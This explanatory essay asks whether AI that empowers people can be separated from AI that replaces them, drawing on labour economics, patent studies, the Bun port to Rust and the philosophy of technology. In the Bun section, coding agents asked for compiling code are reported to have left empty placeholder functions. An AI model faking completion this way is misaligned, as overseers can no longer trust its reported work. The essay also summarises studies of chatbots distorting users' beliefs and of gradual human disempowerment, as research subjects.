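# Are AI that empowers people and AI that replaces them separable technologies?

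## What would it mean for empowering and replacing AI to be separable?

An insurance company can use the same AI model, unchanged, to handle claims in two ways. In the first, the model reads each file, lists the missing documents and the policy clauses that apply, and passes the list to a clerk, who decides the claim. The clerk gets through more files than before and makes fewer mistakes. In the second, the model does the same work but then approves or refuses the claim without human review, and the company moves the clerk to answering phones.

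Many people who think about where AI is heading ask governments, funders and laboratories to build AI that strengthens people's capacity to act before, or instead of, AI that acts in their place. That only makes sense if people can tell the two kinds of AI apart and advance one without also advancing the other. The claims office example makes this look doubtful, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a working product includes much more than the model, and the two arrangements may differ a lot in those other parts.

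### Agency and employment

Losing control and losing a job are different, though easily confused. *Agency* is the capacity of a person or group to form goals, make decisions, and carry them out. *Amplifying AI* is AI whose use leaves people able to decide and achieve more than they could without it. *Displacing AI* is AI whose use moves decisions or work from people to machines, so that people's part matters less.

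Having agency is different from having a job. A technician at a chemical plant might have a secure, well-paid job but be required by contract to follow instructions from a headset about which valve to open and when. She sets no goals and makes no decisions at work. A man who has been unemployed for two years might use a chatbot to contest a benefits ruling, follow his daughter's medical treatment and run a neighbourhood campaign about a dangerous crossing. He can now do things he couldn't do before.

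*AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (Beacock, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes something like the second case. The study, by researchers at Google and the firm Gemic, followed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore through diaries, interviews and visits. One parent in Singapore, new to the subject of autism, used a chatbot to learn enough to judge whether a son's clinicians were competent. A German flight attendant credited AI with helping her get past a gap in her skills and make music. Both gains were outside paid work, and both are gains as the users perceived them. Beacock and colleagues warn that feeling greater agency may not lead to material effects or lasting capacity. Few participants felt more powerful in relation to society at large.

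A user's satisfaction is weak evidence of amplification. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chat assistant, for signs that a conversation could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of user feedback, people gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion.

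Handing something over doesn't always reduce a person's agency, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains satellite positioning, and can still see the situation accurately and act on what matters to them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes to catastrophe, adds the condition that people keep ways to change the objectives, the rules and who holds authority, as they do all the time when they delegate decisions. A clerk who lets the model sort the day's files, and can re-sort them, has delegated in this sense. The clerk on the telephones has not, because they can't change how the model now decides claims.

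### Partners or substitutes

The contrast between empowering people and replacing them is older than the AI that now makes it urgent. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) proposed that people and computers should think together as partners. He had informally studied his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. He wanted the machine to take over that part, while people set the goals, framed the hypotheses, chose the criteria and judged the results.

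He contrasted this partnership with systems that engineers had tried and failed to automate fully. The operators who remained in those systems were "there more to help than to be helped", like the technician with the headset.

Two of Licklider's remarks are hard to reconcile with the idea of two separate technologies. He expected the contributions of person and machine to blend so thoroughly in many operations that an analyst would struggle to separate them. He also thought the partnership was probably temporary. Machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most of what it does, and the interim might last 15 years, or 10, or 500. In this founding text, partnership looks more like a long stage on the way to replacement than an alternative to it.

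Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, defined augmentation as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it as far as they need to, and solve it. His example is an architect working at a large screen with a computer he calls the "clerk". The architect tries out walls and windows, and the clerk calculates that one window will throw glare onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect then decides what to do about it. Engelbart argued that the extra intelligence resides in the whole system of a trained person together with their language, methods and equipment. If that is right, amplifying intelligence is a property of that system and not of the computer alone.

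Other researchers wanted to build machines that resemble people. In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a test that a machine passes if its answers are indistinguishable from a human's. In the 1960s John McCarthy's laboratory at Stanford set out to simulate human capabilities, while Engelbart worked nearby on extending them. McCarthy thought his project would take about a decade. In the Robohub interview *Turning the lens on robotics reporting*, the journalist John Markoff traces two lasting camps in the field to McCarthy and Engelbart.

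*The Turing Trap*, by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (2022), argues that workers have more power when machines help them do more than when machines replace them. It follows other economists in distinguishing automation, where a machine takes over a task, from augmentation, where a machine makes a person better at a task or able to do a new one. A worker with a bulldozer is worth more to an employer than a worker with a shovel, and jet engines made each pilot so much more productive that demand for flights, and for pilots, grew. In such cases person and machine are complements, and the person remains indispensable. A machine that copies what the person already does is a substitute, and workers have little bargaining power when their employer can replace them.

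Workers can ask for higher pay and some say in decisions partly because their knowledge stays in their heads, where no employer can buy it outright. Once a company has put that knowledge into software, the company can own, copy and concentrate it.

A fully automated economy could still share out its wealth, but people living on their share would have little power to object if those who controlled the technology decided to stop. Brynjolfsson's "Turing Trap" is a situation in which people without power have no way to improve their position. He thinks several groups have too much incentive to bring it about. Engineers like to reproduce human abilities because they know it is possible, and managers find it simpler to swap a machine into an existing task than to redesign the work. Governments contribute too, and he points to the US tax code, which taxes labour much more heavily than equipment.

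The essay doesn't make entirely clear where the difference between the two kinds of AI lies. Some passages attribute the problem to human-like machines as a type, while others say everything depends on what people mainly use AI for and on the rules around it. The distinction matters a great deal for anyone who hopes to sort technologies in advance, and economists still dispute whether that can be done.

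### What is at stake

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) extends the point about bargaining from workers to whole societies. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests tolerably well partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without human labour and thought. A state that depends on its citizens for taxes, soldiers and officials has to keep them educated and more or less willing. States that live off oil revenue need their citizens less and can more easily ignore them. If AI does most of the work, other states could end up in the same position, and firms and governments that held back from replacing people would lose out to competitors. People might stay prosperous on dividends or public payments and still lose their influence. Public payments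 could even make the problem worse, because people would rely on the state for income after losing their economic leverage over it.

If AI can make people more capable without making them dispensable, society has a way to slow this drift. But if every improvement to AI that helps people also improves AI that replaces them, then developing the helpful kind first (an instance of what its advocates call differential technology development) gains little time. There may also be a stage in between, however, since Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI on its own. Where a team's output no longer reflects the values of the person in it, people have begun to lose influence even though they still have jobs.

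Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual accounts of this type include only feedback that makes matters worse, and show societies sliding towards catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects movements, countermovements and open conflict, any of which could redirect or reverse the trend. He is right that the story sounds too inevitable, but he is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people would not notice and coordinate. They answer that economic power would bring influence over politics and culture, which would weaken the resistance. If Jedlička is right, people have more room to choose between empowering and replacing AI, and whether the two are separable becomes a practical question.

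### From the model to the product

We need four technical terms to say where the two might differ. The first is a *general-purpose model*, which a developer trains on broad data, such as much of the text on the internet, and which others can use for many tasks without rebuilding it for each one. The model in the claims office could also translate letters or write software.

The broad first phase of training produces a system that can continue text in many ways. *Post-training* then shapes how the model behaves, for example as a chat assistant or as an agent that carries out tasks. In one common method, people judge which of several answers is best, and the developer trains a second model to predict those judgements. The developer then adjusts the first model towards answers that the second one scores highly. Developers now also train models on artificial examples written to fit a document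 describing how the model should behave.

A *harness* is the software around a model that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. On its own, the insurer's model can only return text about a claim, but it can settle the claim if a harness connects it to the payment system and runs it again after each step.

A *default* is what a product does unless the user or the deploying firm changes it. The claims software might hold every payment until a clerk approves it, or send payments out and let a clerk review them afterwards if one has time.

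### Three tests

"Separable" could mean several things, and a system might be separable in only one sense. The three tests below are this reference's own way of dividing the question, and none of the works above uses them. A system can meet each test fully, partly or not at all.

The first test is whether the two kinds are *identifiable*, meaning one can tell before release which kind a system is. A public fund that wants to pay for amplifying AI needs at least this, because otherwise it cannot tell which systems to fund.

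The second test is whether the two kinds of AI are *independently advanceable*, meaning that someone can improve one without improving the other about as much. Suppose a laboratory makes the insurer's model much better at spotting forged invoices. The clerk makes better decisions, but the insurer also has a stronger reason to replace the clerk. The test depends on the size of this *spillover*, the part of an advance in one kind of AI that also advances the other.

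The third is whether a system is *durable*, meaning that it stays the kind its developer built even after others can adapt it. Customers write their own harnesses and change defaults, and anyone with a copy of a model can train it further.

The answers to these questions can differ for the same technology, as alcohol shows. The ethanol in a solvent and the ethanol in whisky are the same molecule. Makers of industrial alcohol add bitter or poisonous substances, and sometimes a dye, so that buyers can tell the two products apart. This makes the products identifiable, but they are hardly independently advanceable, since a more efficient still makes both cheaper. The separation is moderately durable. During Prohibition in the United States, bootleggers employed chemists to remove the additives, but this took effort and sometimes left enough poison to kill drinkers. Blank-firing pistols are less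 durably separate from real firearms. An expert can recognise one, and a manufacturer can improve it without improving real firearms, but criminals have converted some models to fire live rounds using ordinary workshop tools.

With AI, the answer may also depend on which layer one examines. An inspector given only the insurer's model can't tell whether a clerk will decide the claims. If the inspector can also see the harness and the default settings, they can check in a minute whether payments wait for a clerk's approval, but the insurer may be able to change that setting just as quickly.

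## Can one tell from a tool whether it will empower or replace people?

Economists have sorted technologies by their effects on workers for decades, so their categories might help tell the two kinds of AI apart before release. They mostly measure wages, employment and the share of income that goes to workers. People's bargaining power at work depends on all three, though none of them is the same as agency. Economists disagree about whether the categories describe the tools themselves or only what happens once people use them.

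### Five kinds of technological change

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do. A tool can make a worker much more productive and still fail this definition if it also lets everyone else do the work, because expertise earns a good wage only if somebody needs it and few people have it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers, for example, do roughly the same job of directing traffic to prevent accidents. The guards earn around $40,000 a year and the controllers about $145,000, because almost anyone can learn to be a guard in three days, while a controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship.

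They sort technological change into five kinds. *Labour-augmenting* technology makes workers better at the tasks they already do, as when an electrician swaps a hand-operated wire stripper for an electric one. *Capital-augmenting* technology improves the machine, for example by making the electric stripper lighter and faster. Both let the electrician do more work in a day, but if the price of the work falls faster than the amount of it rises, the electrician earns less.

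*Automating* technology takes over the task. A robot that installs cable by itself raises output and makes the skill of installing cable nearly worthless. *Expertise-levelling* technology lets less specialised workers do what once required specialists. With a pulse oximeter, a medical technician can read a patient's blood oxygen in moments. This benefits the technician but may hurt the specialists, since the test previously needed one person to draw the blood, another to analyse it, and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result.

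The remaining kind is *new task-creating* technology. Computer networks, fibre optics and lights that respond to people in the room made the cabling in buildings far more complicated, so electricians had to learn to plan, install and maintain it.

Acemoglu and colleagues count only this last kind as unambiguously pro-worker. Each of the others can lower pay, through falling prices, an obsolete skill or new competitors, while new tasks create demand for know-how that hardly anyone has yet. But they make an exception for Amazon, which created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, mostly in warehouses and delivery. The work was arguably new, but people could learn it quickly and it paid little, so they treat it as closer to "more work" than to "new work". Anyone applying the category therefore has to judge both whether a tool will create new tasks and how hard those tasks will be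 to learn.

Similarly, a developer who knows exactly which task a tool automates still has to know what else the job involves to judge whether the tool will empower or replace people. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but went on strike in 2023 with AI as one of their grievances, although both automate part of writing. Word processors saved them labour that studios weren't really paying for, whereas AI threatens the skill studios do pay for, which is crafting a story. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025), a study of how employers plan for AI in white-collar work, summarises David Autor and Neil Thompson's account of the general pattern. When automation removes the easy tasks from an occupation, the remaining work demands more expertise and pays better, but employs fewer people. When it removes the expert tasks, wages fall and employment grows.

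### Three tools for an aircraft mechanic

Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for the mechanics who inspect and repair airliners, to show how much the details matter. In the United States, these mechanics earn a median of $79,000 a year, and most have federal certification, which requires training and exams.

The *Aviation Maintenance Automator* comes with cameras, microphones and heat sensors mounted on a hard hat. It tells the wearer what to inspect and what to do next, and its makers promise that "any kid with a screwdriver" can use it. They hope to eventually replace the wearer with a robot. An airline using the Automator would have no reason to pay for expertise, so wages would fall even if the airline hired more people.

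The *AMT Assistant*, a tool for aircraft mechanics and technicians (AMTs), is designed for users who know the trade. Technicians upload diagnostic data, photographs and notes. The software prompts them for more information, recommends tests and procedures, fills in the regulatory paperwork, and generates practice cases to help junior technicians learn faster. It enables technicians to make repairs they couldn't manage before.

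The third tool, *AMT Liftoff*, retrains aircraft technicians to maintain spacecraft and then supports them on the job. Spaceflight companies need this expertise, and almost nobody has it.

The Automator is pure automation. The Assistant creates some new tasks, but it also levels expertise by letting junior technicians do work that only senior ones could do before, which the senior ones may not like. Liftoff is unequivocally pro-worker in this scheme, but only because the example assumes there are almost no spacecraft technicians for the trainees to compete with. Acemoglu and colleagues note that this won't last, because in a few years the trainees will be established technicians and a new version of Liftoff will bring in competitors for them. They aren't very troubled by this, since most people dislike competition in practice. But it makes labeling tools in advance difficult, because Liftoff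 would change categories as the workforce around it grew, even if its software stayed the same.

The Automator and the Assistant are also more alike than they first appear. Both look at pictures of an aircraft, work out what is wrong and recommend a repair, and one general-purpose model could plausibly do this for both. They differ in how much they explain, who is meant to make the decision and whom the airline hires to use them. American rules require uncertified mechanics to work under a certified one. If the government dropped that rule, an airline might give the Assistant to cheaper, untrained staff, and the Assistant's effects would become more like the Automator's.

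Acemoglu and colleagues concede much of this. They write that most real technologies combine elements of several categories, and that pro-worker AI is "not a fundamentally distinct technology" but a different vision of how to use existing technology. They also describe two real products that illustrate this better than the invented ones. Empowerment Companion is a conversational assistant for cleaners, which a start-up developed with a social enterprise that employs disabled people. It turns work orders into prompts, explains how to remove a stubborn grease stain, and uses computer vision to check that the cleaner has finished the job. Amazon Flex is the app through which Amazon hires, monitors and dismisses delivery drivers. Acemoglu and colleagues guess that the two differ little as technology, although the first is meant to support workers' autonomy and the second apparently to enforce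 central control.

They can't say whether employers will eventually find it more profitable to use Empowerment Companion the way Amazon uses Flex. The tool would need little change, because a camera that can show the cleaner that a floor is clean can also show the manager that it is dirty. Their comparison of the two products is an informed guess rather than a technical study. Still, they advocate building pro-worker AI and make nine policy proposals to encourage it, so a clear technical difference would have suited them better.

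Whether a search tool at the US patent office empowers or replaces examiners depends on what the office asks of them. Examiners can point the tool to a relevant document and ask for others like it, even if those use different terminology. If they spend the time they save on deeper comparisons that weren't feasible before, the tool makes their expertise more valuable. If they only do the same work faster, it may only save labour.

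### Counting tasks

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2018) supplied the task model behind these categories, in *The Race between Man and Machine*. Picture all the work in an economy as a line of tasks, running from N − 1 at the old end to N at the new end. The line is always one unit long, because new tasks replace the oldest ones. Machines do every task below some point I, and people do the rest. In the simplest version, every task receives the same share of spending, so the share of income that goes to labour is just the share of tasks that people do:

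labour's share = N − I

Suppose there are 100 tasks, spread evenly from 0 to N = 1. Machines do the 40 tasks below I = 0.4, people do the other 60, and labour's share is 60 per cent. If machines take over ten more tasks, I rises to 0.5 and labour's share falls to 50 per cent. If ten new tasks then appear that only people can do, and ten old machine tasks become obsolete, N rises to 1.1. Machines now do the 40 tasks between 0.1 and 0.5, people do the 60 between 0.5 and 1.1, and labour's share returns to 60 per cent.

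Acemoglu and colleagues think a better wire stripper has little effect on labour's share. In the model, this is because the electrician still strips the wires, so neither I nor N moves. A lower share also needn't mean lower pay. If automating ten tasks raised total income from 100 to 130, workers' share would fall from 60% to 50%, but their pay would rise from 60 to 65.

Historically, I does not seem to have moved steadily towards N. Labour's share of income in the United States rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite plenty of automation, and has fallen over the past four decades. In manufacturing it dropped from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the long stability mainly to new expert tasks, which used to arrive fast enough to offset automation.

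The recovery from 50 to 60 per cent in the example also doesn't show who gets the new tasks. Between 1940 and 1980, new work appeared in factories and offices, largely where automation was removing it. After 1980, automation affected production and clerical workers most, while much of the new work went to professionals, technicians and managers. New well-paid work that required a degree did little to help a clerk who lost her job in 1990.

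A single AI model could cause both moves. In the claims office, the model takes over reading files, and I rises. Cheaper claims handling may then lead the insurer to offer cover that used to cost too much to administer, and it may need people to negotiate unusual claims or investigate complaints about the model's decisions. If so, N rises too. The two moves may differ in size and timing. A laboratory can test in advance which existing tasks a model can do, which gives some idea of how far I might move. It can't run the same test for N, because the new tasks depend on what people later think of doing with the model.

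### One worker's automation is another's augmentation

The line of tasks treats all workers as interchangeable. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) drops that assumption and is more sceptical. It responds to Brynjolfsson and others who want AI researchers to stop using human performance as their target. It argues that automating a scarce skill can augment everyone who lacks it, so whether a tool automates or augments work is a poor guide to who wins and who loses.

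In the model, a job consists of two tasks that are only useful together. One requires a rare skill and anyone can do the other. Each worker has two hours, and a skilled worker spends one on each task to produce one unit of output. A worker without the skill is so bad at the difficult task that no firm will hire them, and they earn a little working on their own.

Then an AI system arrives that does the difficult task. A worker without the rare skill can now spend both hours on the easy one and, with the AI doing the rest, could produce up to two units. Some of that output is lost because coordination suffers when one person no longer handles the whole job, and the firm also has to pay for the AI. Suppose the unskilled worker used to earn 0.6 units in two hours of self-employment, poor coordination reduces output by 30 per cent, and the AI costs 20 per cent of what remains. The two hours now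 yield 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.12 units, almost double the worker's earlier earnings. If firms have to compete for workers, most of this goes into wages. The skilled worker loses the advantage of being the only one who could do the job.

In the model, AI can also lower skilled workers' pay before any firm installs it, because the option of using it gives employers a better alternative. The effect on wages also depends heavily on how many people lack the skill. Acemoglu had used an earlier version of the model in which every worker was skilled, and there wages could fall when firms adopted AI. Agrawal and colleagues add a larger group of people without the skill, and total wages rise even though the AI is the same.

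The price of the AI also matters. If using the AI in the example cost half of the output instead of a fifth, the unskilled worker's two hours would yield 0.7 units, and the gain would shrink from 0.52 to 0.1. Agrawal and colleagues leave open whether the owners of AI will have enough market power to keep most of the benefit, and inspecting the tool would not settle that question.

London's taxi drivers are one of their examples. To qualify, drivers have to pass a test on the city's streets called "the Knowledge", and most used to study for it for three or four years. Then phones made route-finding free. Drivers' wages fell, but almost anyone with a car could now do similar work through a company such as Uber. Agrawal and colleagues see this as a scarce skill opening up to millions of people.

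Acemoglu and colleagues also discuss app-based taxis, and decline to call them pro-worker. The average American taxi driver or chauffeur earned 67 per cent of the economy-wide average in 2000 and 55 per cent in 2018. They acknowledge that passengers gained, as did the many new drivers, who now far outnumber the old ones. The two groups of economists agree about nearly all the facts. They disagree about how much weight to give the established drivers' losses, and examining the technology would not settle that.

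Neither verdict has much to do with agency. The new drivers got an income, but an app assigns their jobs and often gives them directions. The gain in agency is clearer for everybody who can now cross an unfamiliar city alone. Agrawal and colleagues give a better example, of a young British landscaper with poor literacy. His mentor used an OpenAI model to turn the landscaper's rough messages to clients into polished emails. The model removed a barrier to running his own business, but it also competes with people who write business letters for a living.

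The label "augmenting" can also mislead, since personal computers and the internet both fit it and still increased inequality. Personal computers descend partly from Engelbart's work on augmentation, and the internet mostly did things that no person had done before. But both mainly benefited people who were already well educated, and computers displaced many middle-income bookkeepers, clerks and factory workers.

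Agrawal and colleagues conclude that researchers and policymakers should look at a tool's outcomes rather than ask whether it copies something people do. This advice seems sound for evaluating a technology already in use, but it is less useful to a funder choosing between two prototypes, which have no outcomes yet. Agrawal and colleagues also suggest that engineers should look for skills that earn unusually high incomes and build machines that let many more people benefit from those skills. One could apply this rule before release by checking how much a skill pays and how many people lack it. However, the rule concerns the labour market rather than the machine, and they say that their model and hand-picked examples show only that the mechanism is plausible.

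### Can a skill spread and keep its value?

Gans objected to the central definition in Acemoglu and colleagues' 2026 essay, which says that a pro-worker technology must both expand what workers can do and make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because few people have it. A tool that gives the same ability to more people will tend to lower the price of that expertise, so meeting the first requirement can make the second harder to meet.

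Gans compares AI that spreads expertise with education. When few people could read and write, those few benefited greatly. Then schools taught everyone, and literacy stopped being much of an advantage. Gans doesn't remember anyone concluding that universal education was bad for workers. Yet under the five-part scheme, teaching people to read looks like an expertise-levelling technology, which has an ambiguous effect on workers.

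The scheme already accounts for part of the objection. Acemoglu and colleagues call expertise-levelling ambiguous because newcomers make the old experts' skills less scarce. The two halves of the definition are also compatible, since the price of a skill depends on demand as well as supply. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008. By 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists, with median earnings of $113,000. Many more people had the expertise than before, but it still paid well because employers' demand for it had grown too.

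But this reply supports most of Gans's argument. Whether demand will keep ahead of supply is a forecast about a market, and people can make opposite forecasts about the same tool. Acemoglu and colleagues describe a system for schools that would read pupils' answers to short quizzes and suggest how the teacher might regroup the class. They expect teachers to develop new expertise in using it, and think schools might want to hire more of them. Gans replies that the system might instead allow more people to teach well, which would make it an expertise-levelling technology. Both predictions are reasonable, and the description of the system gives no reason to prefer either.

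So the five categories describe how a technology has changed the division of work, but one can't tell from the tool itself which category it will fall into. One can say only afterwards whether machines took over tasks, whether new tasks appeared, and whether outsiders took over the experts' work.

Gans would rather start by asking what the market fails to price, as economists did with pollution. He thinks the essay never properly connects its policies to such a failure, though it does describe a possible one. Workers with essential knowledge can sometimes earn more than they could elsewhere, and managers may automate their work to capture that extra pay, even if total output falls. Acemoglu and colleagues cite evidence that firms do aim automation at such tasks. If that is common, a buyer's motives can lead it to replace workers with a tool even where using the tool with them would produce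 more.

The education example also shows that "pro-worker" and "amplifying" are different. Someone who learns to read gains agency, because they can check a contract or follow a political argument, even if literacy is so common that the market pays little extra for it. A profession that restricts entry protects the value of its members' expertise by keeping everyone else less capable. But scarcity still matters for the bargaining power that Brynjolfsson describes. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine a tool that would let anyone do anything without training or judgement. They write that it would have many virtues but would also strip labour of its scarcity value. Nobody would need any particular person's work, even though everyone could do more than ever.

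### Sorting eighty years of patents

The best evidence that economists can separate the two kinds of technology comes from patents. Listing the jobs that machines were taking over had long been fairly easy, but almost nobody had directly measured the new work. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) does so for the United States from 1940 to 2018. The Census Bureau keeps an index of around 30,000 job titles, drawn from what people write when asked about their occupation, and updates it every decade. Comparing successive editions shows when new kinds of work appeared. "Technician, fingernail" entered the index in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. *New Frontiers* finds that most Americans now work in specialities that entered the index after 1940.

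They then collected the text of every US utility patent from the same period and converted each text into numbers that represent its meaning, so that a computer could measure how similar two texts were. As Autor and colleagues explain in the 2022 working-paper version, they compared every patent with two descriptions of each occupation: the job titles in the census index, which describe what the occupation provides, and a government dictionary of occupations, which describes the tasks its workers carry out. They counted a patent as augmenting if it resembled the titles, because it probably improves or extends what the occupation offers, and as automating if it resembled the tasks.

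For example, the method matched a 1999 patent for strengthening fingernails with personal appearance workers, whose job titles include fingernail technician. It classified a 1976 patent for automatic mail processing as automating the work of mail handlers. It also linked a 1979 patent for a wash-and-wear coat to laundry workers, presumably because people can wash such a coat without paying anyone. A patent can be both augmenting and automating, or neither.

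Occupations that attracted many augmenting patents also tended to attract many automating ones. Rising demand for a service gives inventors a reason both to extend it and to save on the labour it needs. Yet augmenting patents raised employment and total wages in the occupations exposed to them, while automating patents lowered both. New job titles followed augmentation but not automation.

Growing occupations might attract more augmenting patents, so the researchers traced patents that descended from breakthroughs two decades earlier, which current demand for an occupation couldn't have caused. Augmenting and automating patents still had opposite effects. The results also suggest that automating inventions have reduced demand for labour more strongly over the past four decades than before, while augmenting inventions have not raised it any more strongly.

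This is a better result for classification than *The Turing Transformation* would lead one to expect. The researchers labelled the patents from their text, without looking at the effects on jobs, yet the text turned out to contain information about them.

It would be a mistake to rely too heavily on the method for a new product, though. The effects are tendencies across whole occupations over decades, and one patent can carry both labels. The method also benefits from some hindsight. It connected a 2014 solar power patent with a broad occupation that included solar photovoltaic electricians, a title that only entered the census index in 2018. Someone classifying the patent when it was issued would have had a list without that title.

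Other patent studies have found different effects on employment. *Exposure of occupations to technologies of the fourth industrial revolution* (2021) reports that Michael Webb found lower employment in occupations exposed to earlier automation technologies, while Katja Mann and Lukas Püttmann found that automation patents raised employment overall. Both findings could be right if the jobs lost in one occupation reappear in another. In that case, whether an invention is labeled as empowering or replacing people depends on whether one counts jobs in a single occupation, such as mail handling, or in the whole economy.

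Researchers have begun to sort AI patents in similar ways. *The Potential Impact of AI Innovations on U.S. Occupations* (2023) adapted the job-title measure to AI patents. *AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) examined whether AI patents emphasised automating tasks or involving people, and concluded that the vast majority suited replacement better than collaboration. This may fairly reflect what inventors are aiming at, but a patent mainly describes what is technically new, which seldom includes the fact that a clerk still makes the final decision. Such a count therefore probably overstates how often the machines will work alone.

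General-purpose models make it harder to tell whether a tool will empower or replace people. A patent for a mail-sorting machine describes a use, which connects the machine to an occupation. A model that can write letters, check invoices and plan cable routes resembles both the titles and the tasks of many occupations. In *New Frontiers*, being both augmenting and automating was one of several possibilities for an invention, but a general-purpose model is normally both.

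### Half a million lines of code

Knowing the exact use may not be enough either. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one use in unusual detail. Bun is a program that developers use to run and package JavaScript code. Jarred Sumner wrote its first version in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must manage the computer's memory themselves. Mistakes in managing it led to crashes and memory leaks. Another language, Rust, catches many such mistakes before a program runs, but Bun had grown to 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner had regarded the choice of language as practically irreversible.

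In May 2026 he moved the whole program to Rust in 11 days, using a pre-release version of Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5. He ran about 50 agent workflows, loops that hand out pieces of work to copies of the model, with around 64 copies working at a time. One copy wrote the code. At least two others, which saw the changes but not the first copy's reasoning, looked for reasons it was wrong, and another applied the corrections.

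Sumner was the only engineer supervising this. He spent about three hours working out with the model how patterns in one language should map to the other, and tried the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Within minutes the agents were undoing each other's work, so he had the instructions changed. Later, when he asked for code that would compile, they left some functions as empty placeholders, and he gave the reviewing agents a stricter rule. He preferred to fix the process rather than the code. He confirmed that Bun's tests, which make more than a million individual checks, were really running and passing, and then decided to merge.

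According to the post on Bun's site, the change cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and introduced 19 known errors, which the team has since fixed. The new code was also put to use. The programmer Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which runs on Bun.

The port is an extreme case of automation if judged by its tasks, since machines did most of the coding and much of the reviewing, both expert tasks. But its effect on Sumner looks like amplification. He chose the goal, set the method, intervened when it went wrong, and changed something about his own software that he had thought he was stuck with. Designing and correcting the loops was arguably a new task as well, so the project fits at least three of the five categories.

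Whether it displaced anyone depends on what Bun would have done otherwise. Sumner estimates that porting by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. Compared with a port by hand, the agents replaced almost three years of skilled work. But he says the team would never have done it that way, because a year without bug fixes or new features was unacceptable. The realistic alternative was to leave Bun in Zig and keep fixing the bugs, so the agents didn't take the porting work from anyone.

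Without the port to Rust, Bun's engineers would have kept finding and fixing memory errors that the Rust compiler now catches. Before the experiment, the team had planned to reduce these errors with stricter coding conventions. Some of that work has disappeared. The engineers gain if they now spend the time on features they care about, but someone loses a job if Bun ends up needing fewer engineers.

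Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if Sumner hadn't had the model, and his account may be biased because he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. His claim is still plausible, since the team had settled on the coding conventions before he tried the port. But suppose a bank had hired three engineers for a year to move a program of the same size, and then bought access to the same model and ran the same workflows. The bank would be using the same software, and it could end the engineers' contracts after 11 days.

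## Is this a dual-use problem like those of biology and nuclear power?

Bun's team and the imagined bank would run the same software, and what happened to the engineers would depend on their employers. This looks like *dual use*, when a technology can serve both a wanted and an unwanted purpose. A fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and power stations and bombs both split uranium atoms. Governments have spent decades trying to allow one purpose while preventing the other, so their methods might also help with AI. But philosophers disagree about whether a tool can favour one use over another, and how far the comparison holds depends partly on that question.

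### Where is the value in a bridge?

Many people think that technology is neutral and that only its uses are good or bad, as in the American bumper sticker "Guns don't kill, people kill". Philosophers seldom defend this view explicitly. Heyndels names one clear exception, Joseph Pitt, whose defence appears in Kroes and Verbeek's *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts* (2014).

Pitt defines a value as someone's endorsement of a state of affairs they prefer, which motivates them to act. Tools have no motives, so on this definition only people have values. He realises that this comes close to settling the question by definition, and adds a challenge. Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, is supposed to have ordered low bridges over the Long Island parkways to keep out buses, and with them the poor and black people who relied on buses to reach the beach. Historians dispute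 the story, but Pitt asks where the prejudice would appear in the drawings even if it were true. One could point to the number that gives the height of a bridge, but another number gives the depth of the roadbed, and nothing in the drawings shows that the first is a value and the second only a measurement.

He relies more on a weaker claim, that even if artifacts could embody values, each would embody so many that saying so would tell us nothing. Everyone who designs, approves, builds or markets a fighter jet makes choices that involve values. The same jet can thrill a football crowd and kill people in a war, so it would be arbitrary to single out one value as the jet's own.

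This argument applies even better to a general-purpose model than to a jet. An engineer who inspected the insurer's model would find billions of numbers, none of which represents the decision to move the clerk to the telephones. The numbers reflect choices by everyone whose writing went into the training data, by the people who compared answers, and by managers who may never have thought about insurance. If Pitt is right, the insurer is responsible for displacing the clerk. According to an essay published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, the neutrality thesis comforts inventors for this reason and seems to favour a general policy of free and open innovation.

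However, that policy doesn't follow from Pitt's argument. A twelve-foot bus can't pass under a bridge with nine feet of clearance, regardless of anyone's values. Pitt accepts that the bridges may have been built because of Moses's wishes, and denies only that they contain those wishes. To separate amplifying from displacing AI, we need designs that make one outcome more likely than the other, and it doesn't matter much whether we call that tendency a value. So someone could accept the neutrality thesis and still think the two kinds of AI are separable.

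### Technologies that require a social order

*Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (Winner, 1980) made the story of the bridges famous, using it as an example of a flexible technology. Builders could have made the bridges higher, and their height determined who could use the road. In the 1880s, the manufacturer Cyrus McCormick II installed moulding machines in his Chicago foundry at a cost of about $500,000. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, but unskilled workers could run them. This let McCormick get rid of the skilled men who had organised a union, and the union was destroyed. He abandoned the machines after three years.

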